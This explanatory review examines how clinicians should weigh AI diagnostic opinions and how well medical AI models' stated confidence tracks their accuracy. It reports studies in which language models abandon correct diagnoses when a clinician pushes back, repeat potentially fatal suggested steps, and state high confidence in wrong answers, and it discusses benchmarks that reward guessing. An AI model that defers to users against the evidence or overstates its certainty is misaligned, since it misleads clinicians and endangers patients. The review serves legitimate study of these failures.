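A 10% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 5.7 and 0.22 gives 0.14, or a 12% chance. The conflict raises the chance only slightly because 5.7 × 0.22 is about 1.3.

A confidence signal can break this near-tie. Suppose the AI labels each flag as high or low confidence, with a likelihood ratio of 30 for high-confidence flags and 2 for low-confidence flags. If the clinician thinks the patient is healthy, the chance of disease is 43% after a high-confidence flag and 5% after a low-confidence flag. Under either of the thresholds above, the clinician should order the test only if the flag is high-confidence.

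The AI still flags 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones, so it is no more accurate than before. But 59% of the sick get a high-confidence flag, compared with 2% of the healthy. When only the AI is positive, about one in five of its flags would be high-confidence, and those cases would include most of the sick patients the clinician had missed. The clinician's confidence matters in the same way, since "probably healthy" is weaker evidence than "certainly healthy".

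### What real accuracy figures imply

Real AI tools are sometimes more accurate than clinicians. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found eight studies that tested AI and clinicians on the same patients. The AI's sensitivity and specificity were both 88%, while the clinicians' were 77% and 80%. If half the patients had cancer and the errors were independent, the AI would be right in about two thirds of disagreements, whether it was the AI or the clinician who diagnosed cancer. The real figure is uncertain, because the eight studies used different kinds of scan and clinicians of varying experience.

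In screening, the low base rate matters more. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports similar sensitivity for radiologists (69.9%) and an AI tool (67.1%), but higher specificity for the AI (93.0% compared with 77.6%). The likelihood ratio of a positive result was therefore about 10 for the AI and about 3 for a radiologist. Roughly 1.6 women in every 1,000 had cancer. If the errors were independent, a woman flagged only by the AI would have about a 6 in 1,000 chance of cancer, compared with about 2 in 1,000 for a woman flagged only by the radiologist. The AI's flag deserves more weight, but it would still be wrong more than 99% of the time when the radiologist disagreed.

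### When both make the same mistakes

Experts and AI tools often don't make errors independently, although it is convenient to assume that they do. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among X-rays with the same correct answer, those given higher probabilities by the AI also tended to get higher probabilities from radiologists working without it. This is unsurprising, since a faint or misleading shadow can fool both of them.

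Suppose that in the invented clinic, the clinician and the AI miss the same 9% of sick patients, rather than the 3% expected if their mistakes were independent, and raise a false alarm for the same 6% of healthy patients, rather than 1.5%. Each is as accurate as before. When both opinions are positive, the chance of disease is now 58%, down from 83%. When both are negative, it is 1.2%, up from 0.4%. When they conflict, it is still 12% or 14%, depending on which opinion is positive, although there are fewer conflicts (1,340 instead of 2,270). In this example, shared mistakes mainly make agreement less reassuring and barely affect what a conflict means.

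### Language models that have read the clinician's opinion

Doctors also make a second opinion less independent when they type their own suspicions into a chatbot along with the case. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect on 61 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They tested 21 versions of eight language models, using different reasoning settings. Each version diagnosed the cases alone and, in a separate condition, with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

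When the list came from an expert, all 21 model versions included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain was probably copying, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. The experiment cannot separate copying from better reasoning. When the researchers supplied a list that left out the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. It was largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting was unaffected.

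Independent raters judged that some of the misleading clinician's suggested next steps could lead to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once over 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%.

When a model agrees with a doctor, the doctor needs to know whether it would have agreed even if the doctor were wrong. Lopez and colleagues came close to measuring this by arguing with models that had already chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the argument was for the correct diagnosis, and 97% of the time when it was right and the argument was for a plausible wrong one. A switch to the doctor's diagnosis therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 as evidence that the doctor is right, which would raise a 50% chance to 51%.

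GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched to the correct diagnosis about 27% of the time and to the wrong one about 6% of the time, a ratio of about 4. These ratios are rough because the two rates come from different sets of cases. Its agreement was better evidence than the other model's that a suggested diagnosis was correct, but it kept a wrong diagnosis in nearly three quarters of the cases where the argument against it was correct. Newer models have since replaced both models, and Lopez and colleagues found such large differences between models that their results are weak evidence of how any particular successor would behave.

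A doctor also cannot predict from the quality of an argument how a model will react. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 gave up a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the argument included reasons and in 17% when it was a bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way more often to bare assertions (74%) than to arguments with reasons (43%).

The simplest remedy is for clinicians to get the model's opinion before giving their own, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that agree too easily. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists likewise completed their own first reading before seeing the AI's results. Another remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. A misleading list cut the rate at which GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Telling the model that the clinician was not confident reversed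 the drop, without reducing the benefit of an expert's list.

### Clinicians who use the same AI tool

Two clinicians who consult the same AI tool might both copy its errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with medical trainees who were new to reading scans. In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a workshop on 10 cases and then judged whether 30 CT scans showed lung cancer. Some had AI assistance during the workshop, some during the diagnoses, some during both and some during neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

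The researchers then combined trainees from the same group into simulated committees of three and took the majority vote. They compared each committee's accuracy with the accuracy it would have had if its members' errors had been independent. The difference is the accuracy the committees lost because their members made the same mistakes.

| AI assistance | Average trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent | Gap (points) |
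|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| Diagnoses only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

The gap among trainees who had the AI while diagnosing was less than half the gap among those who never had it. If trainees were copying the AI's errors, the gap should have been largest among those who had it while diagnosing. Trainees who had the AI only while diagnosing rejected its answer in two thirds of the cases where it was wrong. Trainees without the AI often failed on the same scans as each other, and the AI helped with many of those.

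AI assistance only in the workshop made the trainees' errors coincide more, which He and colleagues suggest happened because it led them to approach cases in the same way. Committees trained this way were still more accurate than committees that had no AI at all, because their members were individually better.

A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, gave similar results. One group had the AI for only the first 15 scans. On the remaining 15, their committees had a gap of 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 for trainees who never had the AI. A group that had seen a simpler version of the AI's output in the workshop had a gap of 5.8.

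These results are encouraging, but they depend on the trainees' willingness to reject bad advice. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were right on only 20% of the images for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even if they erred independently on those images, a majority vote of three would be right on only about 10% of them. The study by He and colleagues also tested only novices, with a single AI system, and offered prizes for accuracy. Clinicians in a busy clinic may copy the AI's advice more often.

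### How radiologists weigh the AI's opinion

A clinician who has good advice and independent information must still combine them correctly. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this. The radiologists read chest X-rays with the AI's probability for each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, which is weaker than a definitive test, though many chest abnormalities have no such test.

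The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions did influence the radiologists, bringing their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

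Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 would be correct for independent evidence. The weights act as powers, so a radiologist with these weights would treat a likelihood ratio of 30 from the AI as 30 to the power of 0.26, or about 2.4.

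In the invented clinic, a clinician who made this mistake of giving the AI too little weight would put the chance of disease after a high-confidence flag at about 9%, when the true chance is 43%. After a low-confidence flag, the estimate would be about 4%, close to the true 5%. The mistake therefore matters most when the AI's evidence is strongest.

This mistake reduces the benefit of advice but does not explain why some advice did harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The harm came from treating the AI's estimate as independent of the radiologist's own. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a certain abnormality, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 60%. The AI's estimate is 30%. That is three times the base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their own estimate. But the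 AI's estimate is based on the same shadow. If the AI usually gives 50% for shadows like this one, its 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower their estimate.

The data fit this explanation. Seeing the AI's prediction raised the average error by about 4 percentage points in cases where treating the AI as independent would move a radiologist in the wrong direction. It lowered the error by almost 10 points in cases where doing so would move them in the right direction without overshooting.

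About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. A perfect combination of the two sources would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, a modest gain over the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

### How often does the team beat both members?

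Most studies find that clinicians do better with AI than without it, including most of those that Strong and colleagues reviewed. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI assistance improved accuracy at every level of training, though dermatologists gained the least. But these results do not show that the clinician contributes anything. A clinician could improve simply by copying a much better AI, and the AI alone would do at least as well.

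A stricter test is whether the team beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by the physician Rajiva Gupta in Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies that found clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams beat both of their members, and some did worse. Some of the teams that beat both may have done so by luck, because in a small study, a team that is only as good as its better member will still come out ahead about half the time.

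An earlier meta-analysis, which also covered fields outside medicine, reached a similar conclusion. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that it included 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone but not better than AI alone. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that working together improved results when the humans were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

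This pattern makes sense because clinicians who are better than the AI can reject many of its errors and still benefit when it detects something they missed. Those who are worse than the AI have to pick out the few cases where it is wrong, and they lose accuracy whenever they override a correct answer, as the German dermatologists and the Barrett's endoscopists often did.

The average may understate what teams could achieve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies in the broader meta-analysis and attributes the poor results to too little attention to human learning in the experiments. Some combinations have also succeeded, as in the research behind the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

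Medical Economics points out that most of the evidence that AI does better alone comes from simulated exam cases, and that a few studies since 2024 have still found physicians matching or beating the AI. With a real patient, a clinician often knows things that the software isn't told, and the radiologists' gain from clinical histories suggests that such knowledge can improve a diagnosis.

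## How well do medical AI models know when they are wrong?

In the invented clinic, a confidence signal could break the near-tie between the clinician and the AI tool because the tool's high-confidence flags were more reliable than its other flags. Few language models have provided such a good signal in medical tests. When researchers prompt them for a confidence rating, most give almost the same rating to wrong answers as to right ones, and many rate both too high. The best recent models are fairly well calibrated on exam questions, but good calibration alone does not help a doctor find the wrong answers.

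### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a language model answers 100 medical questions and gives a percentage with each answer, its stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| All | 100 | 74 | 74% |

A calibration plot shows stated confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Both of this model's points lie 15 percentage points below it, so the model is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would indicate underconfidence.

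The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap in each bin and average the gaps, with more weight on the fuller bins:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

For this model, the ECE is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.80| = 0.15. A perfect score is 0.

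A second model that is right just as often but states 74% confidence every time would have an ECE of 0 on these questions. However, its confidence scores would not help a doctor who has time to check only 40 of the answers choose which ones to check. Checking 40 at random would find about 10 of the 26 errors. With the first model, the doctor could check the 40 answers given at 80% confidence and find 14.

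The first model is worse calibrated but has better discrimination, meaning it is better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A model that assigns the same confidence to every answer scores 0.5, and one that assigns every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.

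The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.95² = 0.9025 for a wrong one.

| | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
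| First model (states 95% or 80%) | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.59 |
| Second model (always states 74%) | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| First model, relabelled 80% and 65% | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |

The second model has a better Brier score than the first, although it doesn't help the doctor choose what to check. In the last row, someone who has seen the results relabels the first model's 95% as 80% and its 80% as 65%, which removes the overconfidence and leaves the ranking unchanged. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because relabelling cannot separate right and wrong answers that have the same confidence score.

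### Exam questions and radiology reports

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties. Each question also appeared in two rephrased versions, which made 1,965 in all. The models had to divide 100% among the four options. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Half of the models appear here:

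| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

The abstract puts the largest gap at 5.4 points, for GPT-4o, but the paper's own table has 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B.

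Seven of the 12 models were clearly overconfident, and Qwen2-7B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 30 points. Less accurate models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o was underconfident, with average confidence 11 points below its accuracy. Qwen2-72B resembled the model that always states 74%. Its average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but it was only 2 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

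A small gap between a model's average confidence when right and when wrong does not prove that it has no discrimination. The first model in the worked example averages 89.7% when right and 86.9% when wrong, yet its 80% answers are correct noticeably less often than its 95% answers. Its scores cover so little of the scale that the gap could hardly be large. The models in the exam study used much more of the scale, and the standard deviation of their confidence in wrong answers ranged from 9 to 28 points, larger than the gaps of 2 to 6 points between their averages. Omar and colleagues conclude that the confidence scores give no meaningful threshold for deciding which answers are safe, and for these models that seems right.

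Newer models do better. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues asked six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a public collection based on Indian medical exams, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they showed the model its answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The last column below is a benchmark calculated from the accuracies. It shows the ECE each model would have if it always claimed 100% confidence, which equals its error rate.

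| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it had always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |

An expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 is easy to achieve when accuracy is around 90%, because a stated confidence of 100% on every answer would give an ECE of about 0.1. Gemini 2.5's error was only slightly lower than it would have been with 100% confidence on every answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about half what it would have been. GPT-5-nano looks as poorly calibrated as Gemini 2.5, but it made many more mistakes and its stated confidence reflected them better.

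Boie and colleagues also found that the average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. They warn that a single figure for all of medicine can hide such differences. Part of the spread is probably due to the difficulty of the questions, since the models were most accurate on skin and least accurate on preventive medicine, and hard questions leave more room for overconfidence. Chance also contributes, since on 100 questions even a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence would typically show an ECE of about 0.02.

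Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so an ECE of 0.10 does not mean that the model will give at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten decisions. A model that was always right and always stated 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.10 but give no wrong recommendations.

Unlike exam questions, patients' questions about their scans often have no single agreed answer. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 real radiology reports and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. They ran every question both with and without details such as the patient's age. Grok rated 69% of its answers 10, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated most of theirs 9. Of the 146 answers with a clinically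 significant error (131 according to the abstract), 129 (88%) had a confidence rating of 8 or more.

The 88% is less informative than it looks, because nearly all the answers scored 8 or more, whether right or wrong. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a test on the Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o likewise gave scores of at least 8 to 94% of its wrong answers and 99% of its right ones. The radiology figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more encouraging than the total. They imply that only about 3% of its answers scored below 8, and that checking just those would have caught 10 of its 26 clinically significant errors, though ten errors are too few to rely on.

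Shin and colleagues report almost no correlation between confidence and answer quality (0.124 at most). The grading may partly explain this. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded all the answers. Radiologists checked 1,200 of them and accepted 102 that Gemini had marked as ambiguous or incomplete. At the study's failure rates, Gemini would have marked down only about 110 answers in a sample of that size. If most of the supposed failures were in fact acceptable, no confidence score could have predicted them.

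### When the right answer is not on the list

A doctor may give a model too little information, or a list of diagnoses that leaves out the correct one. In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tried to reproduce both situations with five models and 500 MedMCQA questions.

To simulate missing information, the researchers added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to otherwise unchanged questions. The models' confidence barely changed. GPT-4o's, for example, fell from 90.9% without a warning to 89.5% with the strongest one. Ignoring the warnings was sensible, because nothing was actually missing from the questions and GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall (78.4% without the warning, 80.4% with it), but the researchers treat it as a failure to respond to uncertainty. The experiment does not show what the models would have done if a test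 result had really been missing.

In the other experiment, which is more informative, the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy, normal questions | Confidence, normal questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, correct option deleted | Wrong and over 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
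| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | over 99% | 76% |

(The paper's figures for the fifth model, LLaMA-3, do not add up.)

Good calibration on questions that have a correct option does not guarantee a sensible response when there is none. GPT-5 was well calibrated on questions that included the correct option, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040. When that option was removed, it chose a wrong one four times out of five, and its confidence fell by 12 points while its accuracy fell by 64. GPT-4o chose the safe option twice as often, but was far more confident in its wrong answers.

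The wording of the safe option probably made the models look worse. It said that the information was insufficient, but the questions did contain enough information to determine the answer, which was missing from the list. A doctor who knew the answer would have wanted to write "none of these" and might have hesitated to choose the safe option. Even so, the wording does not justify high confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

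### The newest models with medical results

The most recent models with published medical calibration results appear to be Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested both on autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083, although their Brier scores were almost the same (0.104 and 0.109).

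Claude was probably underconfident, which would explain why these figures seem to conflict. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.27. A model that is right 95% of the time but always states 70% confidence has the same ECE but a Brier score of 0.11. Claude's results are close to the second pattern, and it gave 18 of its 200 answers a low confidence rating, while Gemini gave none. Underconfidence can also do harm, because it may lead a doctor to reject good advice, but ECE alone would have made Claude look more dangerous than Gemini.

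As of early October 2026, there seem to be no medical calibration results for any model released since the middle of the year.

### Why stated confidence runs too high

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them varies greatly in strength.

One possible cause of poor calibration is training models to give answers that people like. A language model first learns to predict text, and a later stage of training rewards the answers that people or grading programs prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart of GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions before and after this later stage. The probabilities the model assigned internally to options A to D were well calibrated before it and less so afterwards. This is good evidence that the later training can damage calibration, but it comes from a single 2023 model and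 concerns internal probabilities rather than a stated percentage.

Models may also have learned to express confidence the way people do. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* notes that stated confidence usually falls between 80 and 100, often in multiples of five, much as a person might pick a round number. This explanation is plausible but still needs to be tested.

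The best-argued cause is scoring that rewards a guess over "I don't know". Developers compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

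They propose stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 75%, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose three, and abstaining would score zero. An answer with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. A model would therefore score best by answering only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

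The follow-up in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how accuracy scores reward guessing on a test of general knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The researchers then had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so the safer version would have scored lower on an ordinary leaderboard.

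This argument is mathematically sound, and the effect on developers' choices is very likely, though harder to measure. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first paper, which lends some authority to their account of what developers optimize but perhaps also gave them a reason to blame the tests. The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it explains less well why the model then states 95% confidence, because the tests don't require a percentage.

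Some tools cannot abstain, however uncertain they are. A typical image classifier computes a score for each of its labels and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the only labels are "fracture" and "no fracture", even a badly blurred image gets one of the two. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know", which is true of any classifier designed this way. Adding an option to abstain only partly solves the problem for language models. In the experiment with deleted answers, the models had this option, but even the best one used it in only 38% of cases.

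Unfamiliar cases cause errors for a different reason. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthdays will belong to people the text never mentioned. A model can only guess those. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a well-calibrated model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least roughly that share wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Later training can teach it to abstain instead of guessing.

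The usual dose of a common drug appears in thousands of documents, while a rare reaction between two drugs may appear in a single case report. It is reasonable to expect models to make more confident errors about the rare reaction, but none of the medical studies above sorted its questions by how often the facts appear in the training text.

Incomplete records are the remaining possible cause. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes a test of whether models could recognize when a patient's notes left the diagnosis uncertain. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were right in 45% to 65% of published case reports, and 52% on average. In one case, the notes did not meet the criteria for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, and could also have fitted autoimmune hepatitis, but DeepSeek-R1 did not recognize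 the uncertainty. A smaller model built for the task, ConfiDx, was right in 80% to 90% of cases, which suggests that the weakness comes from how developers train the general models, not from a fixed limit of the technology.

Giving a model more information about the patient does not always improve its answers. In the radiology study, the odds of a poor answer rose by 11% when the models also received the patient's age, sex, race and insurance, though the difference was barely significant. One model told an 87-year-old about a rib fracture, although the report mentioned no fracture and said there was no relevant change. The model had apparently relied on what is common at that age instead of on the report.

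### Moving a classifier to another clinic

An image classifier or risk model can be perfectly calibrated where its developers tested it but badly overconfident at a new clinic, even if nothing was wrong with its training. This usually happens because the disease is rarer there.

Suppose 20% of patients at a specialist hospital have a certain disease, and half of those who get a score of 50% turn out to have it. The odds of disease are 1 to 4 before the score and 1 to 1 after it, so a score of 50% multiplies the odds by 4. A general practice now installs the same tool, and only 2% of its patients have the disease. The odds before the score are 2 to 98. If the disease looks the same in both places, the score still multiplies the odds by 4:

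odds = (2 ÷ 98) × 4 = 0.082, which is a chance of about 7.5%

The screen shows 50% in both places. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Score on the screen | True chance, 20% of patients ill | True chance, 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 95% | 61% |

A general practitioner who trusted the 80% would be wrong about three times in four. The tool would still rank patients in the same order, however, so its discrimination would be unchanged. If the practice knows its own base rate, it can correct every score using the same calculation. A tool developed in the general practice and moved to the hospital would instead underestimate risk, showing 50% for patients whose true chance was about 92%.

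A similar problem arises when developers train a classifier on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, which they may do to include enough examples of a rare disease. A score of 50% then means only that the image is as typical of ill patients as of healthy ones. If 2% of the patients the tool is used on are ill, a patient with that score has a 2% chance of being ill.

The correction works only if the disease looks the same in both settings. Patients at a specialist hospital often have advanced disease, while those in general practice may have early signs that the classifier has rarely seen. A different scanner or a younger population can have a similar effect. In those cases, the score no longer multiplies the odds by 4, and the practice has to test the tool on its own patients to learn what the scores mean.

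### Do results on exam questions carry over to practice?

Most of the evidence on language models comes from multiple-choice questions, which differ from practice in ways that mostly make the models look better. The right answer is nearly always listed, the question contains the information needed to find it, and the marking is unambiguous. MedMCQA is also public, so some models may have seen its questions in training. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which tried to improve models' stated confidence on questions about medical images, calls open-ended clinical answers "a fundamentally harder problem", because they can be partly right or more or less specific. If a model answers "pneumonia" with 90% confidence and the patient has a particular bacterial pneumonia, someone must decide whether that answer counts as correct before anyone can judge whether the confidence was too high. Even on multiple-choice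 questions, the stated confidence of the two small models the paper tested could not separate right answers from wrong ones when the question needed several steps of clinical reasoning.

Few studies have examined calibration outside exams. The review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration. Existing studies suggest that models' confidence is also a poor guide to which answers are correct in these settings. In *Illusion of competence*, which tested models on microscope images of cells, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for Gemini 2.0.

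*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested models on heart tracings from patients who might have a blocked coronary artery. Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.400, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. A model that always stated 93% would get about the same score as Gemini if it were right on only about 54% of the tracings. ChatGPT's average confidence was lower, at 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong, and its Brier score was 0.230.

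Of these studies, *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* is the closest to a real clinical forecast. It used a language model to predict which patients with bleeding around the brain would later lose blood supply to part of the brain. The model's average confidence was about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, but its high-confidence predictions were still wrong less often than its low-confidence ones. The paper warns that roughly a quarter of the high-confidence predictions were incorrect, though it counted any confidence of 75% or more as high. If most of those predictions were near 75%, about a quarter of them should have been wrong, and the model was well calibrated at that level.

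The amount of overconfidence varies much more from test to test than the poor discrimination does. GPT-4o's average confidence was 11 points below its accuracy when it had to divide 100% among four options, but 12 points above it in the August 2026 test, where it gave one number for its chosen answer. The two tests also used different questions, so the answer format may not fully explain the difference. Either way, a hospital cannot assume that a model's ECE on an exam applies to the hospital's own patients, questions and prompts.

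A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident in the cases where a doctor disagrees with it. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while a doctor who answers independently is right 80% of the time. In 100 such cases, the doctor will contradict the model 18 times when the model is right (20% of 90) and 8 times when it is wrong (80% of 10). The model is therefore right in 18 of the 26 conflicts, or 69%, so its stated confidence is 21 points too high for those cases.

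## How can a model's uncertainty be estimated better?

A hospital can correct a model's confidence percentages against its own past cases, or it can look for a better measure of confidence, for example by asking the model the same question many times. The correction takes little computation and removes most overconfidence, but it does not help a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. The other methods sometimes do, but they usually take more computation, and most of them miss errors that the model makes every time.

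### Rescaling scores on local cases

Relabelling 95% as 80%, as in the earlier example of 100 medical questions, is a simple form of recalibration. In practice, a hospital collects past cases with a reference standard and fits a curve that converts the model's raw confidence into the share of answers that were right. The usual choice, Platt scaling, is an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

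corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × raw confidence + b))

Software calculates the values of a and b that best fit the past cases. If a is positive, the correction does not change how the answers are ranked by confidence.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tried this on models that answer questions about medical images. For stated confidence on open-ended questions, the mid-sized models' average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.419 to 0.042. Rewording the prompt helped much less, and the most useful wording, which asked for several guesses with a confidence for each, left the error at 0.356. The 0.042 slightly overstates the method's benefit, because on a stricter version of ECE, with equal numbers of answers in each bin, the error fell only to 0.100. The method did not change discrimination, which is how well confidence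 separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

The same method works for image classifiers and risk models. The base-rate correction described earlier is enough when two clinics differ only in how common the disease is. Rescaling on local cases also accounts for differences that nobody has identified, as long as higher scores still mean higher risk. It takes very little computation, but someone has to establish the right answer for each local case.

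A method needs new information to change the order of the answers. Byun and colleagues asked each question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy. They used the two sets of answers to compute a score for how likely it was that the model was answering without properly using the image. Combining this score with the model's confidence raised discrimination by 0.053 on average. The gain came mainly from open-ended questions and was inconsistent on closed ones, such as yes-or-no questions.

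### Comparing separately trained models

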